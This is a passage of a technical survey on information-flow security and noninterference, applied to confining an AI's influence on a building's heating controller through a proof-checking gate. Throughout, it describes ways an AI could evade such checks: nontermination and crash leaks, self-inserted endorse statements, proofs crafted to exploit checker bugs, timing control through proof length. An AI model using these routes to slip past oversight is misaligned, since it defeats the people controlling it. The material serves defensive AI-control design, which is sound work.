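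An AI that reads sensors, waits for replies and then decides what to do next is following a strategy, so a proof about it should use the last column. For deterministic systems, though, Clark and Hunt showed in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that it is enough to treat each user as a fixed stream of inputs. With the other parties' inputs fixed, a strategy used against a deterministic controller produces one particular sequence of inputs, which the ordinary definition already covers. The results for the controller with separate queues therefore also hold for an AI that watches the panel.

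*The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) shows that a computer can in principle decide whether a system satisfies nondeducibility on inputs or nondeducibility on strategies, provided the system has a finite number of states and everyone sees a common clock. The result assumes a complete model of the system, which the black-box analyst lacks.

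### When the environment feeds effects back

The intervention in the theorem holds other parties' inputs fixed, but in practice those inputs may depend on what the AI did. Tschantz and colleagues give an example in which Google passes a visitor's search to an advertiser but doesn't use it to choose advertisements. If the advertiser's instructions are held fixed, the search has no effect on what the visitor sees, so Google alone has no interference. But if the advertiser reads the search and changes its instructions, Google shows a different advertisement, so the combined system of Google and the advertiser does have interference.

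The researchers could not control the advertisers, so they studied the combined system. The advertisers' messages then became internal events that could vary freely, rather than inputs that the researchers had to hold fixed.

Something similar could happen in the flats. Suppose the controller reports flat 1's planned demand to the electricity supplier, and the supplier replies with a cap on flat 2's heater. The controller sets that heater using only the cap and flat 2's own setting. For any fixed cap, the schedule has no effect on flat 2. But if the supplier lowers the cap whenever flat 1 plans to use a lot of power, the schedule makes flat 2 colder.

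Here the supplier causes the problem, because its reply depends on the demand report. If the controller and the supplier are both deterministic and the supplier's caps never depend on the report, combining them is safe. The proof is by induction over time. If the caps have been the same in both runs up to a given moment, then the settings of flat 2's heater have been the same too, and so the next caps will also be the same.

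A system built from nondeterministic parts can fail a noninterference test even when each part passes it. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addressed this problem. McCullough had already extended Goguen and Meseguer's definition to nondeterministic systems, calling the result generalized noninterference. In the version John McLean later used, for any two possible runs, there must be a possible run with the first party's inputs from one and the second party's inputs and outputs from the other. The first party's outputs in that run need not match those in either original run.

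The coin that the AI can see shows how two components can each satisfy generalized noninterference but violate it when combined. The first component is the controller, which shows C, reads X and sets Y = X xor C. It satisfies the property because for any X and any Y, some value of C makes Y = X xor C. The second component carries out the AI's strategy. It reads C and a secret bit W, and sends W xor C to the controller as X. It satisfies the property trivially because it has no outputs that flat 2 can see. Together they set Y = W xor C xor C = W, so W completely determines when flat 2's heater starts.

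McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, worked out which properties are preserved under which ways of connecting systems. Generalized noninterference is preserved in a cascade, where each system's outputs feed the next without feedback. With feedback, whether it is preserved depends on the particular systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback.

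A stronger property is McLean's separability, which requires that any possible history of the first party's inputs and outputs can occur together with any possible history of the second's. It still holds under feedback, and the controller with the visible coin violates it, because C and X together determine Y. But separability also forbids harmless influence in the permitted direction. If flat 1's panel displays when the fire door closes, the door affects what the AI sees, which violates separability without endangering the door. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines a "perfect security property" that allows such displays and still holds under feedback. It requires that removing all the first party's events from a run, or inserting any that could have happened at that point, leaves a possible run with the same events for the second party.

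Many tools in use, including Jif and the SPARK Examiner, enforce only progress-insensitive noninterference, a weaker property that allows leaks through whether a program keeps producing output. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems that satisfy this property can become insecure when they run side by side and each gets its turn. A builder who connects two certified components therefore needs to know which property each certificate covers.

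### Writing down what the environment must not do

If the guarantee depends on the environment, the designers can state what they assume about it. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal way to do this. An interface lists a component's input and output variables and three kinds of forbidden flow. Assumptions are flows that the environment must not create, and guarantees are flows that the component must not create. Properties are flows that must not arise from the two together, and both share responsibility for preventing them.

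One example is a car immobilizer, a device that blocks the ignition unless it recognises the key. The secret key must never reach the car's shared communication bus. In one faulty interface, the component guarantees that it creates no flow from the key to the bus, and the environment may not carry the key to either the immobilizer or the engine's control unit. Yet the interface allows three steps that together create the forbidden flow: the component sends information from the key to a debugging port, the environment carries it from that port to the engine's control unit, and the component then passes it to the bus.

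An interface is well formed only if no forbidden flow can arise along a path that alternates between flows the component may create and flows the environment may create. Bartocci and colleagues proved that if an interface is well formed, any component that meets its guarantees can run in any environment that meets its assumptions without creating a forbidden flow. Different teams can then build the parts separately.

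For the flats, the check would find the path from the schedule to the demand report, then to the supplier's cap, and then to flat 2's heater. To block it, the designers can add an assumption that neither the schedule nor the report affects the cap. Someone must then ask the supplier whether that is true, and if it isn't, the controller must stop sending the report or stop obeying the cap.

An interface can help people find a breaker that the designers don't know about. Suppose it lists the power drawn by flat 1's heater as an output and the electricity supply to flat 2's heater as an input. The check then fails until the designers add an assumption that flat 1's power draw doesn't affect flat 2's supply, and an electrician testing that assumption has a reason to look in the basement. If the interface doesn't list flat 2's supply, the check can pass without anyone looking there.

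## Type systems and proofs that compare two runs

An interface lists the flows that a component must not create, but someone still has to show that the component's code doesn't create them. This matters most when the AI output is itself a program. To show that code doesn't create these flows, researchers mainly either label every variable and apply a rule to each statement, or reason about two runs of the program side by side.

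### Labels that form a lattice

Most tools that check labels build on *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). In its model, every variable has a label, and a policy states which labels information may flow between. For the block of flats, a label could be the set of parties who may have influenced a value. Flat 1's heater would have the label {AI, tenant} and the fire door the label {alarm}. Information may flow from label A to label B if every party in A is also in B. If a program adds the AI's temperature setting to the alarm reading, the sum has the label {AI, alarm}, so the program is not allowed to store it in the fire door's variable.

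Denning argued that any consistent policy has this kind of structure, called a lattice. If b := a and c := b are both allowed, then c := a must be allowed too, since the two steps together do the same thing. If c := a + b is allowed, then c := a must be too, because b might be zero. And if a and b may each flow into c, their combination may as well, because a program could copy them across separately and then combine them. Any two labels must therefore have a lowest label that both can flow into, and anything computed from both gets that label. As a result, a sequence of statements is safe if each statement is safe, so a checker can go through a program one statement at a time.

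Most of what follows needs only two labels, trusted and untrusted. Information may flow from trusted variables to untrusted ones, but not the reverse.

### Explicit and implicit flows

The statement door := setting copies the setting into the door's variable, which is an explicit flow. An implicit flow goes through a branch. In "if setting > 20 then door := 1", the program writes only the constant 1, but the setting determines whether it does so. Denning pointed out that information flows even when the condition is false and the assignment never runs. A setting of 21 closes the door and a setting of 19 leaves it open, so the setting affects the door in both cases.

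This makes implicit flows hard to catch while a program is running. Denning gave an example from J. S. Fenton, which looks like this in the building:

```
c := 0;  door := 0;
if setting <= 20 then c := 1;
if c = 0 then door := 1
```

Suppose a monitor starts with c and door labelled trusted, and relabels a variable only when an assignment to it runs. If the setting is 21, the program skips the assignment to c, so c is still 0 and still trusted. The last line then tests c and closes the door, and door stays trusted because c is. If the setting is 19, c becomes 1 and untrusted, but the last line does nothing, so door again keeps its trusted label. The setting has decided the door's position, yet door is labelled trusted in both cases. The monitor needed to relabel c when the setting was 21, even though the assignment to c did not run.

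A checker that analyzes the program text covers both branches of a conditional. It also finishes before the program starts, so the program cannot use its own violations as a signal, for example by triggering a series of errors that someone later reads in a log. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, designed such a check for compilers and offered it as an answer to Lampson's confinement problem.

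### The typing rules and what they guarantee

Denning had argued informally that the check was correct. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) turned it into a type system and proved it correct in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*. Earlier proofs had assumed a machine that updates labels as it runs, which left open whether the machine's labels were right. The 1996 proof used the ordinary meaning of programs, with no labels at run time.

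An expression has type τ if every variable in it has label τ or lower, where trusted is lower than untrusted. A command has type "τ cmd" if every variable it assigns to has label τ or higher. The main rules are:

- Assignment: if x is a variable with label τ and e has type τ, then x := e has type τ cmd.
- Conditional: if e has type τ and both c and d have type τ cmd, then "if e then c else d" has type τ cmd.
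- Loop: if e has type τ and c has type τ cmd, then "while e do c" has type τ cmd.

A sequence has type τ cmd if both of its parts do, and a constant has every type. The checker may also raise the type of an expression or lower the type of a command. Lowering is safe because a command that writes only to untrusted variables also meets the weaker condition of writing only to variables at the trusted level or higher.

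The soundness theorem covers any two runs of a program that has a type under these rules. If the starting memories agree on every variable with label τ or lower, and both runs finish, the final memories agree on those variables too. With τ set to "trusted", changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the final value of any trusted variable.

The proof is an induction over the steps of a run. When the program assigns to a trusted variable, the right-hand side contains only trusted variables, so both runs compute the same value. When it reaches a branch or loop with a trusted condition, both runs take the same path. When the condition is untrusted, the runs may take different paths, but the rules then require the commands inside to have type "untrusted cmd", so neither run writes to a trusted variable there.

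### Three heating controllers

Suppose the AI writes a program for the building's controller. The variables temp (the temperature in flat 1), setting and heater are untrusted. The variables alarm and door are trusted, where alarm is 1 when the smoke alarm sounds and door is 1 when the fire door should be closed. A plain controller might be:

```
if temp < setting then heater := 1 else heater := 0;
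door := alarm
```

The condition is untrusted and both assignments to heater have type "untrusted cmd", so the first line has that type too. The second line copies one trusted variable to another and has type "trusted cmd". To join the lines, the checker lowers the type of the first to "trusted cmd" and accepts the program.

Now suppose the AI also shuts the fire door in cold weather to keep out draughts from the corridor:

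```
door := alarm;
if temp < setting then (heater := 1; door := 1) else heater := 0
```

The conditional rule requires the condition and the assignment to have matching levels. The checker can't lower the condition from untrusted or raise the assignment door := 1 from "trusted cmd", so it rejects the program. The rejection is correct, because a setting of 23 can close the door when a setting of 16 would leave it open.

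The same rule rejects a program that does no harm:

```
if temp < setting then (heater := 1; door := alarm)
                  else (heater := 0; door := alarm)
```

Here the door follows the alarm whichever branch runs. The checker tracks only which variables each branch writes, so it can't detect that both branches write the same value. The programmer can fix this by moving door := alarm below the branch, which gives the plain controller again. But no improvement to the rules would remove the problem altogether. Consider a program that runs a long calculation and then copies setting to door. It is harmless only if the calculation never ends, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every calculation, whether it ends. So a checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a harmful program must reject some harmless ones.

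### When the AI chooses the program

The soundness theorem compares two runs of one program, whereas causal reach compares what happens under different AI outputs, which here are different programs. For example, an AI could write the line `door := 0`, which keeps the fire door open through every fire. The checker accepts this line because a constant has every type. No input to the program interferes with the door, but the AI affects the door by writing the program.

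A stricter requirement closes this gap. The AI's program must have type "untrusted cmd", which means that it assigns to no trusted variable. It may still read the alarm, but no program that meets the requirement changes the door's variable. This in effect treats the AI's choice of program as an untrusted condition, with each possible program as a branch. The plain controller fails the requirement because of its second line, door := alarm, so the building's engineers would have to write that line themselves and let the AI supply only the heater line.

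Both versions assume that a program changes only the variables it names. Denning warned that a flaw in the language, such as failing to check the bounds of an array, allows flows that the program's text doesn't show. An AI-written program could then write past the end of a list of heater settings and overwrite the door's variable. Arrays can also leak a secret when every access is within bounds. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that fills an array with zeros, writes a 1 at the position given by a secret number, and then searches for the 1. The value written is a constant, so the rule for arrays has to account for the position's label.

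A command that produces random numbers also breaks the theorem, because two runs from the same memory can then end differently. We then have to compare probabilities or possible outcomes, as with the coin in flat 2's heating. The theorem also fails if programmers can simply declare an untrusted value trusted, and Volpano and colleagues thought it quite difficult to say what the check would then guarantee.

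### A property of pairs of runs

One can check the 23 °C limit on each run by itself, but checking noninterference requires comparing two runs, as the purge showed. If the fire door closed at the 25th tick in one run, the log of that run alone can't show whether the schedule caused the delay.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) built a general theory around this distinction. They treat a run as a sequence of states and a system as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so it can depend on how runs relate to each other. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the average response time over all runs.

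The distinction matters when someone gives an AI a specification and asks for a program. Specifications often leave some choices open, and the implementation settles them. If every run of the specification has some ordinary property, every run of the implementation has it too, but a hyperproperty that holds for the specification may not hold for the implementation. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. But a system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid implementation, since the specification allows each of its runs. Similarly, a specification might let flat 2's heater start at either 6:00 or 6:10. An AI could write a program that starts it at 6:10 whenever flat 1's first setting is odd, and a check of individual runs would find nothing wrong.

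Some hyperproperties still hold when an implementation leaves out some of a system's runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty 2-safety if two finite runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. One example is the requirement that trusted outputs be the same whenever trusted inputs are the same. Removing runs cannot create a violating pair, so if a system has this property, every implementation of it does too. McCullough's generalized noninterference is not 2-safety because it requires certain runs to exist, and an implementation that leaves them out can violate it.

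### Checking two copies at once

Clarkson and Schneider also proved that one can turn any 2-safety question about a system into an ordinary question about two copies of it. The unwinding proof used the same idea when it ran a full copy of the machine beside a purged one. For program text the method is called self-composition, and Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, developed it as an alternative to type systems. For the heating controllers it works as follows:

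1. Copy the program and add a prime to every variable in the copy, so that door becomes door′ and the two copies share no memory.
2. Assume that the trusted variables start out equal: alarm = alarm′ and door = door′.
3. Assume nothing about setting, temp and heater or their primed versions, so that they may differ in any way.
4. Run the original and then the copy, and prove that door = door′ at the end.

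A proof that compares two runs succeeds for the harmless program that the type rules rejected. The original and the copy each have two branches, so there are four cases. In every case, the original ends with door = alarm and the copy ends with door′ = alarm′. Since alarm = alarm′, door and door′ have the same final value.

The proof fails for the program that shuts out draughts, and a solver can show why by giving a counterexample. In one, the alarm is silent and flat 1 is at 18 °C in both runs, but the setting is 20 in the original and 17 in the copy. The original ends with the door closed and the copy with it open. A type error identifies a suspicious line, while the counterexample gives an engineer a pair of inputs to try on the controller.

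Self-composition takes more work than type checking. A program with ten branches in a row has 1,024 paths, which makes about a million pairs of paths. For loops, a person or tool has to find a condition relating the two copies that holds after every pass, much as someone has to choose the views in an unwinding proof. Type checking needs only one pass over the program text, so it makes sense to use it first and keep self-composition for the programs it rejects. Self-composition also applies to models with physical quantities such as temperature.

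For controllers that run indefinitely, there is no end at which to compare the variables. Engineers usually state requirements for such systems in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", but standard temporal logics describe one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which can refer to several runs in one formula. In the closely related logic HyperCTL, Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) wrote noninterference in essentially this form:

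∀π ∀π′ (out(π) = out(π′)) W (in(π) ≠ in(π′))

Here π and π′ are any two runs, "in" and "out" are their trusted inputs and outputs at a given step, and W means "for as long as the following has not happened". So the door must behave identically in both runs until the alarm does something different in one of them. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that a computer can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies such a formula. For formulas as simple as this one, the computation required grows with the size of the system in the same way as for ordinary temporal logic.

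### Programs that never finish

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues applies only when both runs finish. This leaves a serious gap, as the following controller shows:

```
while setting > 20 do heater := 1;
door := alarm
```

The loop has an untrusted condition and writes only to an untrusted variable, so the checker accepts it. With a setting of 20 the program goes on to obey the alarm, but with 21 it loops forever and the fire door never closes. The theorem still holds, because the run that loops has no final memory to compare. Such theorems are called termination-insensitive. Self-composition as described above has the same gap, because its proof covers only what holds at the end.

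Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit by failing to finish. People had often excused the gap by saying that one bit was the limit. The paper's example program counts upwards from zero, prints each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. The checkers Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner all accept programs like this. In an experiment, a FlowCaml version leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. Each further bit doubles the time, so a credit card number of about 50 bits would take around eighteen and a half days, and leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

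Askarov and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a program can leak if it satisfies their termination-insensitive condition. The condition allows only one possible value for each next output, so an observer learns at each step only whether that output appears. After t outputs, the observer can distinguish at most t + 1 outcomes. If the secret is a random number of N bits, watching t outputs improves the chance of guessing it by at most t/2^N.

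That protects long secrets but not a fire door. An attacker must leak 128 bits to reveal an encryption key, but the AI can keep the door open during a fire by making the program stop once, before the alarm sounds. Crashes work as well as endless loops. Askarov and colleagues obtained the same leak by making the program run out of memory for nested function calls.

One remedy is to ban loops with untrusted conditions. Askarov and colleagues call this draconian for programs in general, but a heating controller could work under the ban, for example by using a loop that always runs 24 times to go through the hours of a daily schedule. The ban doesn't prevent crashes or delays. The theorem compares only final memories, not running times, so an untrusted branch could still delay door := alarm by an hour by starting a long calculation. The safer design is again a separate program for the door, with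 its own memory and fixed time slots.

### Two-run proofs about neural networks

The AI might also hand over a small neural network to run the heater. Type rules help little here, because a typical network computes each output from all of its inputs, so one untrusted input makes every output untrusted. The simplest way to guarantee that an output does not depend on an input is to leave them unconnected. If the network needs the input for something else, the guarantee requires comparing two runs.

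*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applied self-composition to networks of up to 50 neurons by duplicating each network and giving both copies to Marabou, an existing verification tool. One property it checked was fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive input such as age, while keeping the other inputs nearly the same, does not change the network's decision. This is close to noninterference from age to the decision. The requirement applies only when the network's confidence in one of the two copies' decisions exceeds a threshold, because any network that can reach different decisions must switch between them somewhere.

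For a network that rates credit risk, they proved fairness for gender and for age at a confidence threshold of 50%, in under 12 seconds each. For a network that predicts reoffending, they found pairs of inputs where changing the ethnicity changed the decision, in one case at 96.9% confidence. They could prove fairness only above 99.9% confidence, and the proof took nearly three hours. Such a proof covers few decisions if the network is seldom that confident. The method was also limited to networks with two to five outputs.

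Other tools save effort by tracking how the two runs differ. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) criticises an earlier method for analysing each run separately, which discards the fact that the runs have similar inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, calculate limits on the difference between the two runs at every neuron. If the resulting limit on the output is too loose, their tool, SABRE, picks a neuron and treats separately the cases where the difference is positive and where it is negative. It repeats this until it has proved every case or run out of time. They tried it on 817 problems, after first applying an older tool, RaVeN, that does not split cases:

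| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN solved | SABRE also solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together the tools solved 319 problems (39%), with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. The property was also weaker than noninterference. It requires any two inputs within a small distance ε to give outputs within a distance δ, so it limits the effect of small changes only. For the image networks, the proofs covered only images very close to a chosen example.

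A large language model has millions of neurons, hundreds of times more than the largest network in the table. Engineers who want a guarantee about such a model's influence therefore check the programs it writes or track labels in the software around it.

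## Declassification and endorsement as rules for permitted influence

An AI output that influences nothing is useless, so a practical policy has to state which influence it allows. In the examples so far, the AI could set flat 1's heater without restriction because the heater counted as untrusted. Suppose the building's owner now wants to protect that heater too, and to let the AI choose only one temperature setting (setpoint) a day, from 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C. A small program called the gate reads the AI's output at midnight and passes a setpoint to the heater. The AI may influence the heater only through the gate. The definition of noninterference used so far cannot express this policy.

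### Influence through an intermediary

Rushby explained the problem with a device that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. Messages arrive as plain text on the Red side. Red sends the body of each message through an encryption unit, Crypto. It sends the header, which network switches have to read, through a unit called Bypass. The Black side puts the two parts together and sends them out. The policy contains four permissions:

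Red ↝ Crypto, Red ↝ Bypass, Crypto ↝ Black, Bypass ↝ Black.

The policy is called intransitive because Red may influence Crypto and Crypto may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. The ordinary purge for Black deletes all of Red's actions, so the device would be secure only if Black sent the same output whether or not any messages had arrived. Adding Red ↝ Black would solve that problem, but it would also let Red send plaintext directly to Black.

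Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to handle such policies was incorrect. In 1987, Haigh and Young found a satisfactory definition, which deletes an action only if no chain of permitted influence connects it to the observer. In Rushby's notation, ipurge(α, u) goes through the action sequence α from last to first, with a set of domains that starts with only u. If an action's domain may interfere with a domain in the set, ipurge keeps the action and adds its domain to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the action. Security is defined as before, with ipurge in place of purge.

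For example, suppose the AI submits 20, the gate runs, and the AI then submits 22. To find what may affect the heater, ipurge works backwards through these actions. It deletes "submit 22" because the AI may not interfere with the heater. It keeps the gate's action and adds the gate to the set, then keeps "submit 20" because the AI may interfere with the gate. The heater's behaviour may therefore depend on the 20 but not on the 22, which the gate hasn't handled yet. If the heater responds to the 22, the AI has bypassed the gate.

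Only one of the three unwinding conditions changes. Step consistency required that if two states look the same to the heater, they still look the same to it after any action. The gate violates this, because the two states may contain different requests from the AI, and the gate's action makes the difference visible to the heater. Rushby's weaker condition requires this only when the two states also look the same to the domain that acts, which here is the gate. A heater that reads the AI's request directly still violates local respect, because submitting a request would then change what the heater sees.

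The ipurge definition is rather permissive. Suppose the tenant can also send requests to the heater, through a second gate. The AI submits a request, the tenant submits one, and then both gates run. Since ipurge keeps all four actions in order, it lets the heater's behaviour depend on whether the AI or the tenant submitted first, although neither gate has that information. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) ranks five definitions by strength, and the one based on ipurge is the weakest. The second weakest rules out this example because it lets each domain pass on only information the policy allowed it to receive. Sending both kinds of request through a single gate also avoids the problem.

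An intransitive policy doesn't restrict what the intermediary does. Rushby noted that specifying Crypto and Bypass is a separate problem. A Bypass that forwarded whole messages in plain text would satisfy the policy. Similarly, if the building's policy let the AI influence the clock, which is allowed to influence the fire door, even the controller with a single queue would pass, because the AI's commands delay the door only through the clock's ticks. The engineers should therefore choose an intermediary small enough to examine completely.

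### What, who, where and when

Declassification is a deliberate, limited exception that lets a secret out. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity, an exception that lets untrusted data influence trusted state. Keeping the AI's output secret would not protect the heater. The AI case needs endorsement because the output is untrusted and the heater is now trusted.

Declassification and endorsement both weaken the original guarantee of noninterference. Cecchetti points out that information-flow systems have traditionally given strong integrity guarantees only when there is no endorsement, which real systems need. Askarov and Myers (2011) say in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* that defining what security remains is a continuing challenge.

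Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the existing answers by four questions about a release, and suggest that the same questions apply to endorsement. For the heating they could have these answers:

| Question | What a rule can specify | Rule for the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| What? | which part of the data, or how much of it | one of four setpoints |
| Who? | who controls the exception | the engineers, whose program the AI cannot alter |
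| Where? | a path between parties, or a line of code | only in the gate |
| When? | a condition that must come first, or a rate | after a proof checks, once a day at midnight |

A rule that covers one question can leave a gap in another. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number. The gate would have a similar weakness if it limited the AI to four setpoints but let the AI decide when to run the gate. At one run an hour, the AI could produce 4^24 (about 2.8 × 10^14) different schedules a day.

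Researchers worked out the exact definitions mainly for secrets, so the programs below are about declassification until endorsement comes in.

### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* defines what information a program may release. The expression declassify(e) has the same value as e but marks that value as one the program may make public. If any two starting memories agree on every public variable and on the value of every declassified expression, and both runs finish, delimited release requires the final memories to agree on every public variable too. For a program with no declassified expressions, this is ordinary noninterference.

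Suppose the wall panel may show the average temperature of the two flats, but each flat's own temperature is secret. This program satisfies delimited release:

```
panel := declassify((temp1 + temp2) / 2)
```

This one violates it:

```
temp1 := temp2;
panel := declassify((temp1 + temp2) / 2)
```

If the flats are at 18 and 22 °C, the average is 20, and it is still 20 if they swap temperatures. The two starting memories therefore agree on the declassified expression, so the panel must show the same number in both cases. The second program shows 22 in one case and 18 in the other, which is flat 2's temperature each time. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate the same attack with employees' salaries. Their type system prevents the attack by forbidding programs from changing a variable before declassifying an expression that contains it. This rule also rejects some programs that satisfy the definition,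 such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity and then declassifies the result.

Delimited release takes its list of exceptions from the program's own text, which is dangerous if an AI writes the program. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a declassify expression in a branch that never runs can make a leak in the branch that does run count as permitted. An AI able to write "declassify" or "endorse" anywhere in its code could in effect grant itself permission. Sabelfeld and Myers mention requiring programmers to declare the declassified expressions in a separate interface, and for an AI's program the engineers should write that interface themselves.

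We get the rule for endorsement by replacing "public" with "trusted" and "declassify" with "endorse". If two runs start with the same trusted data and the same values of all endorsed expressions, they must end with the same trusted data, which is the form of guarantee the gate needs.

### Robust declassification

A program can release only the intended expression and still let an attacker decide whether to release it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learns no more than one who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic define it in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* for programs with holes that the attacker fills with code. For any two starting memories and any attacker code a, if both runs with a in the holes finish and the attacker cannot tell them apart, then no other attacker code a′ may let the attacker distinguish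 the runs from those memories. The attacker's code may not contain `declassify`.

Suppose the secret variable "home" records whether flat 1's tenant is at home. The AI can read the panel and write "setting". This program is robust:

```
if alarm = 1 then panel := declassify(home)
```

It tells the fire brigade whether to look for someone, and the AI cannot set off the alarm. The next program isn't robust:

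```
if setting > 20 then panel := declassify(home)
```

With a setting of 19, the panel looks the same whether or not the tenant is at home, but with a setting of 21, it reveals whether the tenant is there. Both programs satisfy delimited release because both declare that they release "home".

The type system of Myers and colleagues allows a line of code to declassify data only if no untrusted condition has affected whether that line runs. The data must also be trusted. Otherwise, the AI could put a different secret into "home" and the first program would release it during a fire.

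These rules are too strict for some useful programs. Myers and colleagues describe a seller with two pieces of confidential information, who lets a customer buy either one. The customer's untrusted choice determines which piece the program releases, so the program isn't robust, but the seller doesn't mind which one the customer picks. Myers and colleagues therefore add endorse(e), which marks the value of e as trusted. Their security definition treats endorse(e) as if it could return any value, and a program that passes the robustness test under this treatment has qualified robustness. A programmer who writes "endorse" is thus asserting that any value would be acceptable at that point, and the type system cannot check whether that is true.

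### Nonmalleable information flow

Endorsement has a gap of its own, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, illustrate with a password checker. In the building, suppose the AI may change the heating limits if it supplies the manager's PIN:

```
guess := endorse(entry);
ok := declassify(guess = pin)
```

If "entry" is public, the AI can read whatever it puts there, so it has to know or guess the PIN. If "entry" is secret as well as untrusted, the AI's code may contain the line `entry := pin`. The label rules allow this because the PIN stays secret and moves only from a trusted variable to an untrusted one. The check then succeeds even though the AI never sees the PIN. Earlier type systems accept both versions.

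The remedy is transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever could have written the data could also read it. The version with a public "entry" passes, and the one with a secret "entry" fails. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. We can compare the two requirements by running a program four times, with each combination of two secrets and two attacker inputs, and recording every value it computes, declassifies or endorses:

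- Robust declassification: whether the two secrets produce different public records must not depend on the attacker's input.
- Transparent endorsement: whether the two attacker inputs produce different trusted records must not depend on the secret.

The insecure PIN checker fails the definition. If one input is the number 1234 and the other is the line that copies the PIN, the trusted records are the same when the PIN is 1234 and different otherwise. With a public entry, the inputs 1234 and 5678 produce different records whatever the PIN is, because each record contains the endorsed guess. The full definition also exempts inept attacks, in which the attacker's mistake makes the program reveal less than intended.

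Cecchetti and colleagues describe the same flaw in a sealed-bid auction, where Bob can win by submitting Alice's bid plus one without reading her bid. Their rule also rejects Wittbold and Johnson's program, in which a user who sees the coin can control the public output. An AI that submits a plain setpoint can read what it submits, so transparency is easy to arrange for the gate. Transparency becomes important when an AI writes code that handles data the AI may not see.

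### The verifier as a release point

In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, an output reaches the world only with a proof that the verifier accepts. For the heating, the gate is the verifier, and passing an output to the heater is an endorsement. The obvious way to write it is:

```
if check(output) then setpoint := endorse(output)
```

Here "output" contains both a number and a proof. The type system of Myers and colleagues rejects this line because the AI's untrusted output determines whether the endorsement happens. Sabelfeld and Sands likewise suggest robust endorsement, in which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse. This seems to rule out verifiers, since a verifier has to base its decision on what the AI submits.

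Changing the order solves the problem:

```
request := endorse(output);
if allowed(request) then setpoint := number(request)
                    else setpoint := 18
```

The function "allowed" checks that the number is 16, 18, 20 or 22 and that the proof is valid. The gate now endorses whatever arrives each night, then decides what to do with it. Because endorse may return any value, a proof about the rest of the program must cover every possible request, including one the AI designed to exploit a bug in the proof checker. The label "trusted" on the request means only that the engineers' code is now responsible for it. All the protection comes from "allowed", so that function belongs to the trusted base unless someone proves it correct.

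The analogy between a verifier and a release point holds for the path that influence takes. An information-flow proof can guarantee that the AI affects the heater only through the gate. That guarantee is necessary because even a perfect verifier is useless if the AI can write directly to the heater's queue. But the proof would also succeed if "allowed" accepted every request, just as a Bypass that forwarded everything would satisfy Rushby's policy.

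Whether an admitted setpoint is harmless depends on the safety specification and the world model behind the AI's proof. The gate will accept a proof for 22 °C, for example, even if the world model omits the circuit breaker. Unlike the seller of information, who is indifferent to what the customer picks, the owner is indifferent among admitted setpoints only if the specification captures everything the owner cares about.

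The proof is also part of the AI's output, and a single setpoint can have many valid proofs. If the gate stores each proof in a file that another trusted program reads, the AI can influence that program by choosing which valid proof to submit. The gate should therefore discard the proof after checking it. It should also pass on the setpoint at a fixed time, rather than when the check finishes, so the AI can't control the timing by writing a longer proof. Lampson's masking rule would require the same.

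### One of four setpoints a day

Let g(output) be the setpoint that the gate produces, which is 18 °C if the output is missing, malformed or unproved. Suppose the engineers have proved that the gate computes g, that the AI has no other path to the heater, and that the heater and the fire door have separate queues. On any given day, with the same history and the same inputs from everyone else, three things are then guaranteed about the controller:

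- If two AI outputs have the same value of g, every trusted variable that the controller uses after the gate has run is the same in both cases. The heater can therefore behave in at most four ways that day, however long or devious the output is.
- The fire door and flat 2's heater setting are the same for every AI output, because the policy contains no path to them from the gate or from flat 1's heater.
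- The AI's choice takes effect at midnight and stays in force until the next midnight.

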